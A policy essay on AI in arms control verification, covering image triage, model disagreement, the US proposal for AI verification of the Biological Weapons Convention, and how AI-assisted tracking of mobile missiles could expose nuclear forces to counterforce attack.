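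Surveillance cameras have a similar problem of volume. A camera that takes a picture every ten minutes produces almost 13,000 in 90 days, and nearly all of them show nothing relevant. If software could safely discard 99%, a reviewer would have about 130 left. But if the software wrongly discards a picture, the reviewer will never see it. Checking a random sample of the discarded pictures would show whether the software often fails, but would probably miss one wrongly discarded picture of fuel leaving a storage pool. The agency could also have human reviewers and the software examine the same recordings for a time, to estimate the software's error rate before relying on it.

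Language models could help analysts find information in scientific papers. Analysts now search by keyword and can miss papers that use different words. Parada and colleagues suggest a system that retrieves relevant passages from the agency's library and has the model answer from them. Analysts can check the answer against the passages, and the agency can update the library without retraining the model. Using retrieved passages reduces invented answers but does not eliminate them, and the model will repeat false claims if the library contains them. The report warns that states could use AI to forge evidence to incriminate a rival or hide their own activities.

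Software can help only if it has informative data. Plants that extract plutonium from used reactor fuel release krypton-85, a radioactive gas. If their operators published daily release figures, analysts could subtract the known releases from air measurements and look for signs of an undeclared plant in the remainder. Operators have been reluctant to publish these figures, according to the German Foreign Office's 2021 study. Hidden centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium, are the hardest to detect from a distance because they release very little. For sensitive sites, the study suggests treating the whole facility as a closed box and checking only what passes through the gate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did at two missile factories under the treaty on medium-range missiles.

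### From detection to accusation

If an analyst becomes convinced that a country is cheating, the analyst's government still has to convince others. A score of 0.97 from its own secret model will not convince them. The accused country will say that the model is wrong or rigged, and other governments will have no way to judge.

Raw data is more persuasive. In the dispute over Lop Nur, Norwegian seismologists found the same tremor that the United States had reported, so the discussion could move on to its cause. But governments often keep their best images secret to hide what their satellites can do. Data can also be false before anyone analyses it. Parada and colleagues mention a Swedish agency that hid a government headquarters on aerial photographs by pasting trees and fields over the buildings. A third state is therefore most likely to believe data it can obtain itself.

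An accuser could also publish its model, so that others could run it on the same data and get the same answer. This would show that nobody had altered the result, though not that the result was right. To prevent either side from adjusting its model after seeing the evidence, each could deposit a cryptographic hash of its model beforehand. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, so it would expose any later change without revealing the model. Publishing the whole model is riskier, because the accused could use it to practise evading detection.

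Two rivals could build a training set together, with each side supplying examples and checking the other's labels. Each could hold back some examples as a private test, which would help expose tampering. They would need to agree only on what a launcher or a bomber looks like, not on whether anyone had cheated. The shared dataset would still have gaps, especially for new weapons that one side had not disclosed.

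Suppose instead that each side trains its own model, and both models examine 1,000 sites to decide whether each contains a launcher. If each model is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, they will disagree about 95 sites and both be wrong about only two or three. Analysts can then re-examine the sites where the models disagree, and have good reason to trust the results where they agree. But if both models learned from the same flawed examples and made identical mistakes, they would never disagree and would both be wrong about 50 sites.

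Disagreement between models would be more dangerous in a crisis. Each government would have a reason to believe the model that supported its own position, and could present that model's output as objective. The two sides could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance how to respond to a disagreement, such as by taking a new image from a different angle or asking the host to display the site to satellites.

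A consultative commission like New START's is well suited to such requests because its private meetings let a government explain or correct an anomaly without being publicly accused. Technical staff on the commission could also run both models on the same images and trace the reason for a difference. A commission cannot make a country answer, and New START's could not prevent Russia from suspending its participation in the treaty. It would be most useful for honest mistakes and small violations, which are also the cases where software is most likely to be wrong.

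The finding would probably have to come from an international body with its own experts to persuade countries outside the dispute. The IAEA's statute allows member states to send it information, and several investigations of undeclared nuclear activity began that way. The agency checks such information itself, by methods that have ranged from comparison with its own data to what its former director Mohamed ElBaradei called "google searches and common sense". An AI result from a member state would need the same checks.

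### The proposal for biological weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing and possessing biological weapons but has no formal verification system. Negotiations on a legally binding one collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. On 23 September 2025, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust".

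The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on a blog about chemical and biological weapons, examines what came next. Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, and the White House and State Department published no document explaining it. On 15 December the United States held a lunchtime event in Geneva. The American flyer for it, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as a topic. At the event, Thomas DiNanno, who later made the accusation about Lop Nur, said AI could help with tasks such as filling in the declarations that members exchange, flagging worrying research, monitoring supply chains, tracing the source of an outbreak, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned effective verification only at the end, without connecting it to AI. The speakers avoided questions about how to prepare AI for verification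 and how to test whether it works.

Most of these ideas could be useful, but few would verify anything. Screening DNA orders is the most concrete. It could stop a terrorist from buying the genes of a dangerous virus, but a government with its own DNA synthesis equipment would not need to place an order.

Reactions to the proposal were mixed. NTI welcomed it and was already planning a pilot project on using AI to find signs of high-risk biological work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that AI would certainly not solve every verification problem, but thought diplomats were missing the political opening that Trump's speech had created. Russia called the proposal "brilliant", but in December it blocked the agenda of the convention's annual meeting. CBW Events (2025), which publishes daily reports on the talks, took DiNanno's attendance as a sign of high-level interest but noted that many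 aspects remained unresolved.

The negotiations on strengthening the convention continued in 2026 without an American design for the system. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) covers the August session and does not mention the AI proposal, though delegates did much of their work behind closed doors. The draft report under negotiation would set up a new group to discuss compliance and verification. The United States questioned the draft's references to "legally-binding" measures, even though it had promised to enforce the convention. By the end of the session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, at least informally, but the talks work by consensus, so any country can block the rest. The final session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) questions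 whether the August session made enough progress to finish on time.

Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* makes the legal point that AI cannot create a verification regime that the convention's members have not agreed to. Even with their agreement, laboratories would be much harder to check than missile silos. A silo has one purpose, takes months to dig and stays where it is, but the same fermentation tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a technician can clean it within hours. A small vial is enough to start a new culture, so there may be no large stockpile to find. The convention allows work with dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes, and whether work is peaceful often depends on what the staff intend. Companies would also want to keep trade secrets from inspectors and software.

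A classifier would have few confirmed weapons programmes to learn from and a huge number of innocent laboratories to clear. If five of 50,000 laboratories were working on weapons, a model that wrongly flagged only 1% of the innocent ones would produce about 500 false leads. Analysts can usually rule out a false missile site from a picture, but clearing a laboratory could mean visiting it, interviewing the staff and reading the records, and the convention has no inspectors.

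The Georgetown article suggests a smaller role for AI in helping members collect, compare and interpret information. For example, software could translate the declarations that countries exchange and compare them with published research. If a country declared no work on a certain pathogen but its scientists had published five papers on it, another member could ask why. The software could not determine whether the omission was deliberate or an official's careless mistake.

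## When monitoring exposes nuclear forces to attack

Software that counts a country's mobile missile launchers for a treaty could also help an enemy destroy them, since both tasks can use the same satellites and detectors. An attack on an opponent's nuclear weapons is called a counterforce attack. A country that fears one has reasons to fire early, build more missiles or keep inspectors out, so better monitoring could bring about the dangers that arms control is meant to reduce.

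### Counting launchers and aiming at them

Treaty monitors need to know how many missiles a country has, and they can work this out slowly from fixed sites. The CIA's declassified *Soviet Mobile Missile Summary (Sanitized)* estimated the size of the Soviet SS-20 mobile missile force from its buildings. Analysts identified 29 bases, 21 of them complete or nearly complete, and expected the bases to have 264 single-bay garages once finished. They did not have to track launchers on the road, but a count of garages gives only the number of launchers that would fit, which may differ from the number that exist.

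An attacker needs to know where each launcher will be when the warhead arrives. During a half-hour missile flight, a launcher driving at 40 km/h could reach any point within 20 km, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. A day-old picture is almost useless for targeting a moving launcher, though it is good enough for counting launchers under a treaty.

Pictures of bases can also help an attacker, however. Podvig (2021), in *A note on mobile missiles*, translates a Soviet military document from about 1990, according to which only about 20% of mobile missile regiments were normally on patrol or in field positions. The rest stayed at bases whose locations an attacker would know, and would leave in a crisis. An enemy with frequent pictures of the bases could see whether it still had time to strike before the missiles left. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges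 to nuclear stability*, warn that detecting preparations to leave could create "perceived windows of opportunity" for a pre-emptive attack. Weekly pictures of a base are therefore much safer for the host than hourly ones, and either would be enough to count garages.

### Vaynman's argument

The political scientist Jane Vaynman developed the most careful version of this objection. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, builds on earlier work with Andrew Coe about why arms control is rare. The argument runs roughly as follows:

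1. Rivals sign a treaty only if each prefers it to carrying on without one, for example in an arms race.
2. Each side must therefore see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that it gains a military advantage.
3. The same information often does both. A list of bases to check is also a list of targets.
4. Some monitoring works from outside a country, without its permission. A treaty that relies on this kind reveals nothing new, so technology that improves it makes treaties easier to sign.
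5. Other monitoring needs the host's consent. The host will be readier to give it if the inspecting side can prove that it collects only what the two agreed, which Vaynman calls demonstrable control.
6. Technology that helps cheats hide violations forces inspectors to ask for more access, which increases the risk to the host.

Vaynman concludes that cheap small satellites make treaties more likely and that AI, on balance, makes them less likely. AI would help a country analyse its own satellite images, which favours agreement. But a government will not share its algorithms to reassure a rival, because it may also use them in other military systems and because even a neural network's developers cannot fully explain its output. The inspected country also has more trouble knowing what to hide, since a detail that looks harmless during an inspection might become valuable once software combines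 it with other intelligence. A country that cheats could also use AI to produce false images or exploit weaknesses in the other side's detectors.

Vaynman does not measure any of these effects, so the verdict on AI is a judgement about which is largest. Two events are consistent with that verdict, though both governments also had other reasons for acting. In November 2020, the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed agreed reconnaissance flights, after critics claimed that Russia was using the flights to study American infrastructure. The Federation of American Scientists notes that when Vladimir Putin suspended New START in 2023, he complained that the Americans "keep trying to get to our nuclear facilities".

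The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Treaties that rely on satellites usually forbid the parties to hide the limited weapons from satellite view, so joining such a treaty can expose a force even if the satellites stay the same. Vaynman mentions an indirect drawback of this kind during the Cold War but considers it minor today. Surveillance without consent can also turn a government against arms limits. According to the Soviet document, American satellites would make it risky to rely on mobile missiles alone after 2000. It therefore recommended that Soviet negotiators get rid of bans on relocating silos and on new types of heavy missile, so that the military would have other ways to protect its forces.

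### The case that hiding no longer works

Governments have traditionally protected nuclear weapons by hardening them, as in a concrete silo, or by hiding them. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that technology is making both methods less effective. More accurate missiles threaten hardened silos, and what Lieber calls a revolution in remote sensing threatens hidden forces. The two had earlier warned that the United States "could conceivably disarm" Russia or China of long-range nuclear weapons in a first strike, according to a review published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars. They advise the United States to improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal. Other countries could reasonably take that advice as a reason to hide more of their nuclear forces and disclose less about them.

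AI strengthens their case because finding a launcher means sorting huge amounts of data quickly. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles. Analysts now have data from far more sensors, and software to compare it.

Faster analysis would be most dangerous when combined with weapons already near the target. In ChinaTalk's podcast *Nukes and AI*, the former White House arms control official Pranay Vaddi describes the United States trying to destroy a launcher in a forest. If the intelligence is slightly old, it might need two or three nuclear weapons. A conventional weapon already circling in the area could strike soon after the order, so the United States would no longer have to reserve a nuclear weapon for that target. Vaddi thinks such efficiencies might eventually allow a smaller American arsenal. But the launcher's owner would lose the half-hour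 in which the launcher could drive away. The circling weapon would first have to survive the owner's air defences, which is much harder over Russia or China than over Iraq.

### Gaps in tracking

Fetter and Sankaran examined how closely satellites could follow mobile forces. Optical satellites have enough light and a clear enough sky over land only about 30% of the time. Using hourly weather data for 2021, they found that two American submarine bases and two bomber bases were all visible at the same time for only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours.

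Radar satellites avoid those gaps, but continuous coverage requires many satellites. A 2007 study by the US Congressional Budget Office considered a network of 21 large radar satellites for tracking mobile launchers. The network could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40% of the time. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that 75% coverage would take 88 satellites, or 300 at a resolution of 10 cm. Each extra satellite would have cost about $1 billion, which made these larger networks far too expensive.

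Companies now build small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. But each can survey only about a hundredth of the area that one of the large ones could, so matching a large satellite would take about a hundred small ones and cost $500 million to $1 billion. That saves much less than the price of a single small satellite suggests. On these figures, small satellites are good value for looking often at a few known bases, which is what a treaty needs, but less so for searching the 40,000 to 50,000 square kilometres that one Soviet division of road-mobile missiles patrolled. Fetter and Sankaran point out that hundreds or thousands of them could still provide persistent coverage.

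After each gap, software has to find the same launcher again among other vehicles. Suppose it loses a launcher 20 times a day and picks the right vehicle 95% of the time. The chance that it follows the right one all day is 36% (0.95²⁰). If a better classifier picks correctly 99.5% of the time, the chance rises to 90%. Better image recognition could therefore help an attacker a great deal, even without new satellites.

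The owner can respond by making its missiles harder to recognise. *The hunt for mobile missiles* (2020), from the American foreign policy institute FPRI, describes the contest between mobile missiles and those hunting them as coevolution, in which each side keeps adapting to the other. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile whose launcher looked like an ordinary articulated lorry and would have been hidden among hundreds of thousands of real ones. Fetter and Sankaran also suggest that a country could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy radio transmitters for each real one, with AI generating convincing messages. Such methods protect a force from attack but make it nearly impossible to count for a treaty.

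Even if an attacker tracked a mobile launcher perfectly until the moment of attack, the launcher could still move while the attacker's missile was in flight. The attacker could try to destroy every place the launcher might have reached. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take up to a dozen warheads if the launcher had to stay on one road, and at least several dozen if it could choose between roads or drive across country. A rough calculation gives a similar figure for the larger case. If one warhead destroys any launcher within an area of 40 square kilometres, covering 1,250 square kilometres takes about 31 warheads. The attacker could instead send new coordinates to the missile in flight, but the United States has not given its nuclear missiles this ability, for fear that an enemy would interfere with the signal.

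Submarines are even harder to track from space. A fast submarine near the surface raises waves of 10 to 20 cm, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to point it. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres produces no detectable surface waves. These figures apply to radar satellites, not underwater sensors.

### How many launchers would survive

Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 90% chance of locating each one, independently of the others, and destroys every launcher it locates. On average, ten survive. The chance of finding all 100 is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100,000, and the chance that three or fewer survive is under 1%. To have an even chance of finding them all, the attacker would need a 99.3% chance of locating each one.

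This result depends more on the assumption of independence than on the 90% figure. Launchers of one type have similar vehicles, covers, radio procedures and operating habits. A classifier that learns to recognise one of those features may find every launcher at once, or miss them all if the owner changes that feature. The table compares three cases in which the attacker finds 90 launchers on average.

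| How concealment fails | Chance of finding all 100 | Chance that 20 or more survive |
|---|---|---|
| Separately for each launcher | 0.003% | 0.2% |
| Half the time the attacker finds all 100, and half the time it finds 80 | 50% | 50% |
| Nine times in ten the attacker finds all 100, and otherwise it finds none | 90% | 10% |

When launchers share weaknesses, an attack on them is much more likely either to succeed completely or to fail completely. The attacker could hardly know in advance which would happen. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a country might not practise all its countermeasures in peacetime, in which case the attacker cannot test its software against the full set. The owner cannot be sure of the outcome either, because it does not know what the attacker's software has learned. It can reduce the danger by hiding its launchers in several unrelated ways.

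These odds protect small arsenals much less. If a country has ten launchers instead of 100, and the attacker has the same independent 90% chance of finding each one, the attacker finds them all 35% of the time. Britain normally has only one or two missile submarines at sea, so the discovery of one could be almost as serious as the discovery of all of them.

### The Soviet estimate of 80 targets

The Soviet estimate that 15% of mobile launchers would survive to destroy 80 American targets comes from Podvig's 2025 paper on false alarms, which cites the document from about 1990. The 15% figure does not appear in the Russian text. According to that text, the Strategic Rocket Forces as a whole could hit up to 80 targets in retaliation, and mobile missiles would hit 90% of them. That is 72 targets, a number equal to about 15% of the 483 warheads then on mobile missiles, so the 15% is probably a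 share of warheads rather than launchers.

In 2021 Podvig explained the figure of 80 differently, by assuming that the missiles on patrol would survive. Roughly one train would be on patrol, carrying three missiles with ten warheads each, along with 50 road launchers with one warhead each. Together they make up 53 of 267 launchers, or about 20%, and carry 80 warheads. On either explanation, the Soviet Union could have lost at least four fifths of its mobile force and still destroyed dozens of targets. The ten survivors in the worked example could hit ten targets if each carried one warhead, or 100 if each carried ten.

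Soviet planners were not satisfied with 80 and wanted to be able to hit 200, a number Podvig calls arbitrary. They also assumed that American satellites could recognise a launcher only once every one to four days. They planned to respond with longer patrols, less predictable routes and electronic countermeasures. Satellites now pass far more often, so the planners' estimate is a poor guide to how many launchers would survive today.

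A country may not feel secure even if its nuclear forces could still retaliate after an attack. In the late 1970s, American analysts often assumed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90% of American land-based missiles with 210 of its own. Podvig's *The window of vulnerability that wasn't* (2008) points out that the remaining American forces could still have destroyed more than 70% of the Soviet economy's value, but many Americans doubted that their deterrent would work.

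AI could cause similar doubts even if it doesn't work very well. In *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* (2026), Manpreet Sethi, a nuclear policy scholar in New Delhi, argues that deterrence holds because no attacker can be certain of destroying every weapon. But Sethi also expects the fear of AI-assisted tracking to push governments towards keeping weapons ready for immediate launch. The numbers support both points for large arsenals. A few weapons that stay hidden and survive are enough to deter a cautious attacker, but their owner still has to worry that an overconfident attacker will strike.

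### Limits that protect the forces

Negotiators could try to let each side count the other's weapons without helping it target them. Whether a limit on monitoring can be enforced depends mostly on whether it restricts what the host country shows or what the other side's satellites record.

| Limit | What it denies an attacker | Enforceable if each side has its own satellites? |
|---|---|---|
| Markings shown only at base | A label to follow on patrol | Yes, the host removes them |
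| Short viewing windows, with a yearly cap | Extra views of open silos and warheads | Yes, the host closes the door |
| Large patrol areas without position reports | Declared current positions | Yes, the host does not report them |
| Delayed or coarse images | Current positions and fine detail | No, except for images from a shared supplier |
| Rules on stored data and trained models | Movement patterns and training examples | No, except inside jointly controlled equipment |

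The START treaty of 1991 already used large patrol areas. Each regiment of road-mobile missiles had to stay within a deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometres. A division of four regiments could therefore have up to 500,000 square kilometres, more than ten times the area it actually patrolled. The limits did not apply when missiles dispersed for military operations. The United States could check numbers at the bases, but the treaty did not require the Soviet Union to say where a launcher had gone.

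Russia, China and the United States all have their own satellites, so delaying shared images by six hours would do little to protect their mobile launchers from one another. The delay would work well if both sides depended on the same supplier of images, because a launcher moving at 40 km/h could travel 240 km in that time, and the picture would reveal little beyond the division's general patrol area. Delayed, coarse images would be more useful as evidence for other governments and the public, because they could support an accusation without giving everyone a current list of targets.

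Viewing windows work because the host decides when to open the door. In the proposal for satellite inspections, Morić and Korda suggest sending the time and place of each display over a secure channel and keeping the window very short, so that other countries have little chance to watch. A silo doesn't move, so opening it doesn't reveal a new location.

Displays of mobile launchers are riskier because the labelled pictures could be used to train a classifier for targeting as well as one for treaty verification. The host could put a marked cover over the launcher so that a satellite could count it without recording how it looks on the road, but the cover would make it easier to replace the launcher with a dummy.

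Rules about data would be the hardest to enforce. A government could promise to delete its pictures after each count, but outsiders could not check for copies, and a model trained on the pictures would retain information from them. Vaynman notes a similar problem with human inspectors, who remember what they saw even if the host confiscates their notes. A device that both sides control could enforce some limits. For example, a sealed camera at a base gate could report only how many launchers have passed. Vaynman suggests that rivals develop such tools together from the start, as American and Soviet experts sometimes did during the Cold War. The device would not stop satellites from photographing the same gate.

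Limiting weapons would avoid this problem. If destroying one moving launcher takes about 31 warheads, the 1,550 deployed warheads New START allowed could destroy only about 50 launchers. A new cap would protect mobile missiles whatever the satellites recorded, but it would also have to cover weapons New START did not count, like the circling ones Vaddi describes.
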